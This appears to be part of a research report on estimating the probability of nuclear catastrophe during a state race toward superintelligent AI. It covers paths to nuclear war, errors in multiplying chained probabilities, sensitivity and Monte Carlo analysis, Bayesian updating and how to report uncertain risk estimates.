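People are bad at noticing what a list of possible causes leaves out. In research from the 1970s, reprinted as *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people hardly noticed, and experienced mechanics did little better. For nuclear war, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists identifying the scenarios as a major challenge for this kind of analysis.

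The model by Baum and colleagues can serve as a checklist. It has 14 scenarios in two groups. In six, a state knows it is not under nuclear attack but feels threatened, and it strikes first after a war or crisis escalates. The escalation can be intentional, or inadvertent, as when conventional fighting happens to endanger the other side's nuclear forces. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes a nuclear attack has begun and fires what it thinks is a retaliation. The table also counts the 60 historical incidents that Baum and colleagues collected, including the one nuclear war, in 1945.

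| Path to nuclear war | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct conventional war, intentional escalation | 11 | Sino-Soviet border conflict, 1969 |
| Proxy war, intentional escalation | 9 | Suez crisis, 1956 |
| Crisis without war, intentional escalation | 9 | Berlin crisis, 1961 |
| Direct conventional war, inadvertent escalation | 2 | Israeli teams assemble bombs, apparently without orders, 1967 |
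| Proxy war, inadvertent escalation | 0 | – |
| Crisis without war, inadvertent escalation | 3 | A bear sets off an alarm and nuclear bombers head for the runway, 1962 |
| Unauthorised detonation of a state's weapon | 4 | Attempted coup in the Soviet Union, 1991 |
| Detonation of a weapon built by a non-state group | 4 | The sect Aum Shinrikyo buys an Australian ranch to mine uranium, 1992 |
| Accidental detonation at home | 3 | Two bombs fall on North Carolina, 1961 |
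| Accidental detonation abroad | 0 | – |
| Military exercise mistaken for an attack | 3 | NATO's Able Archer exercise, 1983 |
| Other event mistaken for an attack | 7 | The moon rises over a radar in Greenland, 1960 |
| Human error in a warning system | 3 | A technician loads a training tape, 1979 |
| Technical fault in a warning system | 2 | A computer chip fails, 1980 |

The counts do not measure how dangerous each path is. A zero means only that Baum and colleagues found no case, and they searched more thoroughly for some kinds of incident than for others. American incidents are also better documented, and historians disagree about how close any incident came to nuclear war.

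For each row, the estimator can check whether the source for b includes it and whether the race would make it more likely. The 2024 survey includes every path, because its question covered any nuclear event that killed more than 10 million people. Hellman's model covers only wars between the United States and Russia that grow out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, so a b from that source needs the risk from other paths added. The attack term, d × s × e, covers only a war that begins with a strike on the project, so m has to include the race's effect on every other path.

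The m of 2 allows only for more frequent crises, so it leaves out some of those effects. Rendall and colleagues warn that states losing ground in a race may automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons. This would make a human error or technical fault more dangerous even in calm periods. Suppose calm periods and crises each carry half the background risk. If the race doubled the risk in calm periods and tripled the number of crises, m would be 2.5. They also point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race could make a war over the island more likely. Such a war need not involve any attack on an AI project.

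The attack term omits cyberattacks and covert sabotage. If 55 per cent of detected projects suffered covert action, and 0.5 per cent of those cases ended in nuclear catastrophe, this would add 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.005, or about 0.17 percentage points, over the window. That is small compared with the 0.9 per cent from missile strikes in the central case, but slightly more than missile strikes contribute if e is 5 per cent. The attack term also omits an attack by the leader to preserve its monopoly, which needs its own values of d, s and e and may happen after the window has closed.

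Leaving out a path to catastrophe makes the estimate too low. An estimator can check for this by imagining that a particular path became far more dangerous. If the estimate would stay the same, it omits that path. The workshop forecasts for the United States and China fail this test because they assign no nuclear risk to the fighting itself in a war over Taiwan.

### Multiplying chances that do not fit together

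Each probability in the chain must be the probability of that step given that the previous steps have happened. The National Academies describe this rule for event trees, which are diagrams that trace what could follow from an initial event.

An estimator can easily miss that a historical rate breaks the rule. Rivals attacked 20 per cent of all serious nuclear programmes, including any that nobody detected in time. If rivals detected 60 per cent of the programmes in time, they attacked a third of those they detected. Multiplying 20 per cent by a d of 0.6 gives a 12 per cent chance that a rival detects and attacks a programme, instead of the historical rate of 20 per cent. The central s of 5 per cent doesn't need correcting, because it comes from ten nuclear-armed states whose rivals mostly knew about their weapons.

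Writing the chain out in words, with "given" before every condition, usually reveals the problem. If the condition for one step does not match the outcome of the step before, the product has no clear meaning. It may be too low, as here, or too high, as when someone multiplies the chance of any sabotage by the escalation probability for missiles.

### Assuming independence

Even correctly matched probabilities can mislead if the estimator uses a single average for each. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, list the assumption of independent events among the limitations of fault trees. If two parts of a machine each fail one time in a thousand, both fail together one time in a million if the failures are independent, but one time in a thousand if a single fault always breaks both. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty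 Logic* (2022) describes a real case in which engineers assumed independence in a fault tree for a pressure tank. A later analysis that allowed for some dependence found that they had underestimated the chance of failure.

In a race, tension between the governments raises several parts of the risk at once. Baum and colleagues explain that when tension rises, wars and crises start more often and each is more likely to lead to a nuclear strike. Some false alarms also become more common, and leaders are more likely to believe them. If tension doubled both the number of dangerous events and the chance that each one led to war, the risk would quadruple.

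The same effect appears in the central case if its averages combine two kinds of race. Suppose half of all races are calm, with m at 1, s at 0.01 and e at 0.1, and half are tense, with m at 3, s at 0.09 and e at 0.5. The averages are still 2, 0.05 and 0.3, but the window probability is now 1.3 per cent in a calm race and 6.1 per cent in a tense one, which averages 3.7 per cent instead of 3.3. The one-off risk from an attack rises by more, from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent.

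Dependence can also work in the other direction. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, China might refrain from attacking if it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race, but this would require a dangerously close race, with almost all resources for AI development going into superintelligence. An estimator who lowers s for that reason should also raise the technology risk. If s falls from 5 to 1 per cent and the technology risk rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the total in the central case rises from 5.2 to 6.4 per cent.

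The window length and the detection probability are also linked, because a rival with more time is more likely to find the evidence. In the high case, the rival has only two years and a 90 per cent chance of detecting the project in time. If an attack takes nine months to prepare, that requires an 84 per cent chance of detection each year, far above the 30 to 60 per cent that seemed reasonable for a capable intelligence service. In the low case, a 30 per cent chance over ten years implies a detection rate of about 4 per cent a year, far below that range. If clear signs of success appear only in the last two years, the implied rate is a more plausible 25 per cent.

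The estimator can find such links by checking, for each pair of inputs, whether learning that one was high would change the estimate of the other. If it would, it is better to work out separate calm and tense cases and average the results than to average the inputs first. Dependence also affects how likely the high case is. If its six inputs were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of being as extreme as that case assumes, the chance of all six being that extreme would be one in a million. Because a tense race pushes several of them in the same direction, the true chance is much higher, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

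## Which assumptions dominate the result

The central estimate of 0.66 per cent a year is much more sensitive to some of its six uncertain inputs than to others. The simplest way to compare them is to move each input in turn from its low value to its high value while keeping the other five at their central values.

### Changing one input at a time

The low and high values here are those of the worked cases in the previous section.

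| Input | Low to high value | Annual rate, per cent | Window probability, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background risk (b) | 0.05 to 1 per cent a year | 0.28 to 2.2 | 1.4 to 10.3 |
| Attack probability (s) | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.52 to 1.6 | 2.5 to 7.6 |
| Crisis multiplier (m) | 1 to 5 | 0.42 to 1.4 | 2.1 to 6.7 |
| Window length (T) | 10 to 2 years | 0.57 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 1.8 |
| Escalation probability (e) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.54 to 0.78 | 2.7 to 3.8 |
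| Detection probability (d) | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.57 to 0.75 | 2.8 to 3.7 |

The background risk, b, has the largest effect on the result. Crises and false alarms, which contribute m × b, make up 73 per cent of the central rate, so a 10 per cent increase in either b or m raises the rate by about 7 per cent. The same increase in d, s or e raises it by less than 3 per cent. The multiplier m matters less than b only because its range is narrower, a factor of 5 rather than 20. The range for s is wider still, at a factor of 30, but s affects only the smaller part of the risk.

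Shortening the window T from ten years to two raises the annual rate from 0.57 to 0.93 per cent but cuts the total from 5.5 to 1.8 per cent. T is therefore a minor input to the annual rate, but it affects the total about as much as s or m does.

The effect of one input also depends on the values of the others. With e at 5 per cent, the value that past fighting between nuclear-armed states supports, raising s across its whole range increases the annual rate only from 0.49 to 0.66 per cent. With e at 50 per cent, the same change in s increases it from 0.54 to 2.4 per cent. Someone who thinks an attack on a data centre would probably stay conventional therefore doesn't need the exact value of s, at least to estimate nuclear risk.

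### The uncertainty in the attack path

For the attack path alone, a little algebra gives each input's share of the uncertainty. The risk from an attack is d × s × e, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln(d × s × e) = ln d + ln s + ln e

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. When quantities are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. So the variance of ln(d × s × e) is the sum of the variances of ln d, ln s and ln e, and each input's share is the variance of its logarithm divided by that total.

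If the three distributions have the same shape on a logarithmic scale, each variance is proportional to the square of ln(high value / low value). The ratio of high to low is 30 for s, 5 for e and 3 for d, which gives squares of 11.6, 2.6 and 1.2. These total 15.4, so s accounts for about 75 per cent of the spread, e for 17 per cent and d for 8 per cent.

Those shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen. The worked cases took e from 0.1 to 0.5, but the working range in the section on escalation was 0.01 to 0.3. Using the working ranges for all three inputs changes how they rank.

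| Input | Range in the worked cases | Share of the spread | Working range | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack probability (s) | 1–30% | 75% | 1–20% | 42% |
| Escalation probability (e) | 10–50% | 17% | 1–30% | 54% |
| Detection probability (d) | 30–90% | 8% | 35–90% | 4% |

Both sets of ranges are judgements, and an input can look unimportant merely because somebody was overconfident about it, so it isn't safe to conclude that s is the most uncertain input. Only d has a small share in both columns, partly because a probability that starts at 30 per cent cannot grow by much more than a factor of 3.

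Research on expert judgement suggests that the ranges are too narrow. The National Academies cite a study by Alpert and Raiffa, who asked people for ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time. The true value fell outside these ranges 41 per cent of the time, and 23 per cent of the time after a round of feedback. Widening every range in the attack path by the same proportion on the logarithmic scale would increase the overall spread but leave the shares unchanged.

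The shares also depend on the assumption that more detection always increases risk. In the toy case where a higher d discourages secret projects, raising d from 0.3 to 0.9 would cut the number of discovered projects by more than half. An input with two opposing effects can appear to matter little in a test like this even when each effect is large.

### Varying everything at once

A Monte Carlo run draws a random value for each input, calculates the annual rate, and repeats this thousands of times. Barrett and colleagues used this method with their model of false alarms. It produces a distribution of rates instead of the three from the worked cases.

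Each input needs its own distribution. Suppose the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, with 5 per cent of draws below the input's low value in the worked cases and 5 per cent above its high value. If the draws are independent, the median rate is about 0.8 per cent a year, and 90 per cent of results lie between about 0.2 and 3.4 per cent. The median is slightly above the central case because an unusually high draw for either crises or attacks is enough to raise the total.

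The top of that range is about 17 times the bottom, compared with a factor of about 230 between the low and high worked cases. The run gives a narrower spread because a high draw for one input usually comes with middling or low draws for others, whereas the low and high cases set all six inputs to their extremes at once.

Assuming that the inputs are independent greatly narrows the range of results, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that assumption. In the attack path, d × s × e varies by a factor of 450 if all three inputs move together from low to high. With independent draws, the middle 90 per cent of results spans a factor of 50. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of s and e, which seems modest for two inputs that both rise with tension, widens that to a factor of about 96. A better run would first draw the level of tension between the governments, then draw m, s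 and e from ranges that suit it. Nobody has data on how strongly tension affects these inputs, so the estimator would have to try several strengths and report how much the results change.

More research could narrow some of the spread between 0.2 and 3.4 per cent, because all of it comes from imperfect knowledge. The National Academies call this systematic (or "epistemic") uncertainty and distinguish it from random uncertainty, such as the roll of a die, which study cannot reduce. Even if we knew the true rate was exactly 0.66 per cent, chance would still determine whether a catastrophe happened in a given year. Research can also widen the range, for instance by revealing a path to war that nobody had considered.

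### Means and medians

Two people who agree on every case can still quote very different figures, because one reports the mean and the other the median. Suppose an estimator gives equal credence (degree of belief) to the three worked cases, whose annual rates are 0.05, 0.66 and 12.25 per cent. The median is the middle value, 0.66 per cent. The mean is

(0.05 + 0.66 + 12.25) / 3 = 4.3 per cent a year

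The high case accounts for about 94 per cent of that mean. Doubling the rate in the low case would raise the mean by less than 0.02 percentage points.

The mean is a better guide than the median to how likely a catastrophe is. Among 300 hypothetical worlds in the first year of a race, 100 for each case, about 12 would suffer a catastrophe, nearly all of them high-case worlds. Someone who doesn't know which case applies therefore faces a risk of about 4 per cent. The median is useful for describing a typical case, but relying on it alone ignores the worlds where most of the catastrophes happen.

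The mean depends mostly on the least credible case. The high case went beyond the working ranges for both s and e, and in the Monte Carlo run with independent draws, fewer than one result in 500 reaches 12 per cent. A credence of one third is surely too high for this case. With 10 per cent on the high case and 45 per cent on each of the others, the mean falls to 1.5 per cent a year, while the median stays at 0.66 per cent. The Monte Carlo run has a mean of about 1.2 per cent. Anyone who quotes a mean therefore needs to state the credence given to the high case, because that choice matters more than all the detail in the other two.

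The National Academies heard that American officials often plan around either a worst-case or a most-likely scenario. Planning for the most likely of these three cases would ignore nearly all of the expected harm, and planning for the worst would ignore how improbable it is.

### What a few quiet years would show

Years of racing without a catastrophe are evidence against the high case. By Bayes' rule, the credence in each case after n such years is proportional to its original credence times exp(−r × n), where r is that case's annual rate. The table starts from equal credences.

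| Quiet years in the race | Credence in the low case | In the central case | In the high case | Mean rate, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 28% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 40% | 39% | 22% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 45% | 42% | 13% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 51% | 45% | 4% | 0.9 |

The high case assumed a two-year window, so the rows for later years apply only if its rate continues, which might happen if one scare followed another.

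In this example, the actual risk stays constant. The mean estimate falls because each quiet year makes the lower-risk cases more probable. Two quiet years barely change the estimate, so a government would be wrong to treat them as proof of safety. Even after twenty, the evidence barely distinguishes the low case from the central one.

Only years inside a race window count for this purpose. The quiet years since 1949 provide some evidence about b, but very little about how much a race for a decisive advantage would multiply b, or whether a government would bomb a rival's data centre.

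The falling mean also affects multi-year totals. Applying the initial rate of 4.3 per cent to all five years gives a risk of 19 per cent. An estimator should instead calculate the five-year risk in each case and then average the results, which gives the correct figure of 16 per cent.

### Errors in the model itself

All these tests assume that the formula is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

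P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the true risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the report is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to a physicist who, in a talk about risks from particle experiments, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no argument is reliable enough to justify.

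Serious flaws are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also discuss a safety analysis that put the chance of one kind of disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance that the argument was flawed would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis had overlooked survivorship bias.

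The risks of an arms race are larger than this, so the correction is smaller. The table below assumes a 10 per cent chance that the model is seriously wrong and, if it is, a 10 per cent risk over the window.

| Case | Window probability from the model | After allowing for model error |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Central | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| High | 22% | 21% |

The low estimate almost triples, the central one rises by a fifth, and the high one falls slightly. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Such doubt reliably raises only estimates that are already very low. Nobody should take the low case's half a per cent at face value, because doing so requires confidence in the formula as well as in six favourable inputs.

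Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of the second kind. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers, who understood the physics, used a model that left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. In an estimate for an arms race, the theory would be inadequate if real leaders do not weigh preventive war as the commitment problem describes. The model would be flawed if it left out a path to war, such as an attack by the leading state to preserve its monopoly. Adding the total risk over a window of time to an annual rate would be a mistake in the calculation.

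The chance that the argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the arithmetic is right. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 68 per cent. "Adequate" means close enough for the purpose, so a flaw need not ruin the result. A model that is wrong by a few per cent would be adequate for an estimate whose inputs are uncertain by a factor of 20.

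Independent replication is the best protection against mistakes in calculation. Having several arguments that rest on different assumptions helps protect against failures of theory. An analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes is a good example. It argued that such black holes would decay, and that if they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. If they were stable and uncharged, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars long ago. The sources for b offer less protection, because history, crisis models and expert opinion all draw on the same few decades.

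A third check is whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more frequent events. The central value of m implies an 8 per cent chance of a major crisis each year. At that rate, there is still a 67 per cent chance of no such crisis in five years, so their absence would prove little. Covert sabotage should be more common, since the earlier central values imply that it occurs in about a third of race windows. It would be a better test if governments reliably noticed and admitted it.

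Ord and colleagues argue that adding an error term to every low estimate would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, dropping it is no more likely to cause a disaster than holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel. This reasoning doesn't apply to an arms race between nuclear powers, which could cause a disaster through several plausible mechanisms.

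### The case against giving a number

The National Academies concluded that the policy relevance of an overall analysis of nuclear risk is "unclear", because there is little direct evidence, many factors interact, and decision-makers have different attitudes to risk. They see more value in studying narrower questions, such as how reliably a detector at a border crossing works, and in comparing the effects of different options.

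*Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) sharply criticizes attempts to quantify the probability of nuclear war as generally incomplete and "easy to poke holes in". One 1985 study used inputs it described as "deliberately arbitrary", yet reported that mistaken launches were a much bigger danger than failing to respond to a real attack. Baum remarks that this finding may have no real-world meaning. Lundgren's estimate for the Cold War included no uncertainty in any of its inputs. A reader who sees "0.66 per cent" may well assume that the second digit is known, even if the calculation rests on guesses.

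But Baum also thinks that some decisions require numbers. Keeping nuclear weapons on high alert makes a deliberate attack less likely, because the attacker can expect a quick reply, but it makes a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose the risk of a deliberate attack is 0.2 per cent a year and the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 per cent. If high alert cuts the first by a quarter and raises the second by half, the total stays at 0.3 per cent. Slightly different numbers would make the total rise or fall, so people can agree on the direction of each effect and still not know which policy is safer.

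A government that races accepts some level of risk, even if no one estimates it. If its leaders value the gain from racing at one twentieth of the harm of a nuclear catastrophe, racing makes sense to them only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk, so by racing they act as though they believe it does. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that arguments for national missile defences and for deep cuts in nuclear forces both depend on the judgement, usually based on intuition, that deterrence is unreliable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), on disaster risks from AI, adds that contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion are normal in risk management. Using them is unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

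Scouras calls it a "misguided concern" that a very wide range would be useless. A finding that the risk might be either high or low would undermine the common belief that it is certainly low. Hellman told the National Academies that even an estimate uncertain by two orders of magnitude can matter for policy. Whether it does depends on the decision. A range from 0.05 to 5 per cent a year is enough to reject a claim that the danger is negligible, but not to settle the question about alert levels.

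Comparisons between options are often easier than absolute estimates, as the National Academies suggest, because shared uncertainties may cancel, but they do not always do so. In the central case, a hotline or treaty that lowered m from 2 to 1.5 would reduce the annual rate by 0.12 percentage points, while measures that halved s would reduce it by 0.09 points. The hotline or treaty gives the larger reduction only if b is above about 0.18 per cent a year, and the working range for b extends well below that. Choosing between the two policies therefore requires an estimate of the background risk, b, which is the kind of overall estimate that the sceptics would prefer to avoid.

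The objection therefore applies most strongly to a single figure given without a range or a list of assumptions, and much less to the calculation itself, which at least lets people see where they disagree. Scouras recommends dividing the problem into parts and asking different experts about each, since no one person knows enough about all of it. A specialist in Chinese politics can then dispute s without taking a position on false alarms.

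### Reporting the result

The National Academies warn that readers can find precise figures more trustworthy than ranges, which tempts analysts to hide the uncertainty exactly when it should influence the decision. The remedy is to round the final result to one significant figure, because nothing in this calculation justifies more. The intermediate steps need more figures so that others can check them.

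Wording also changes how people react. Readers tend to find a 1 in 100 chance more alarming than a 1 per cent chance, because it brings to mind the one case where things go wrong. Words such as "unlikely" are worse, since readers take them to mean very different numbers. It is sensible to give both a percentage and a frequency, and to state the risk over a period that matters to the reader. Before the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the estimated frequency of a tsunami large enough to cause a disaster there was about once in 1,000 years. Over forty years of operation, that is about a 4 per cent chance, which sounds less remote.

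The National Academies also ask for a stated time horizon and for enough openness that outsiders can review the assumptions. For a race, the report should give the annual rate and the window total, the death toll that counts as a catastrophe, and the risk without the race for comparison. It should say whether the headline figure is a mean or a median. A table of inputs should come with it, showing how far the result moves when each one changes. For the central case, the summary might read:

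If a race window opens and lasts five years, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people is about 3 in 100, or 0.7 per cent a year. Without the race, it would be about 1 in 100 over the same period. Other plausible assumptions give 0.2 to 3 per cent a year, and the assumed background risk of nuclear war affects the estimate most. These figures leave out accidents with the technology itself.
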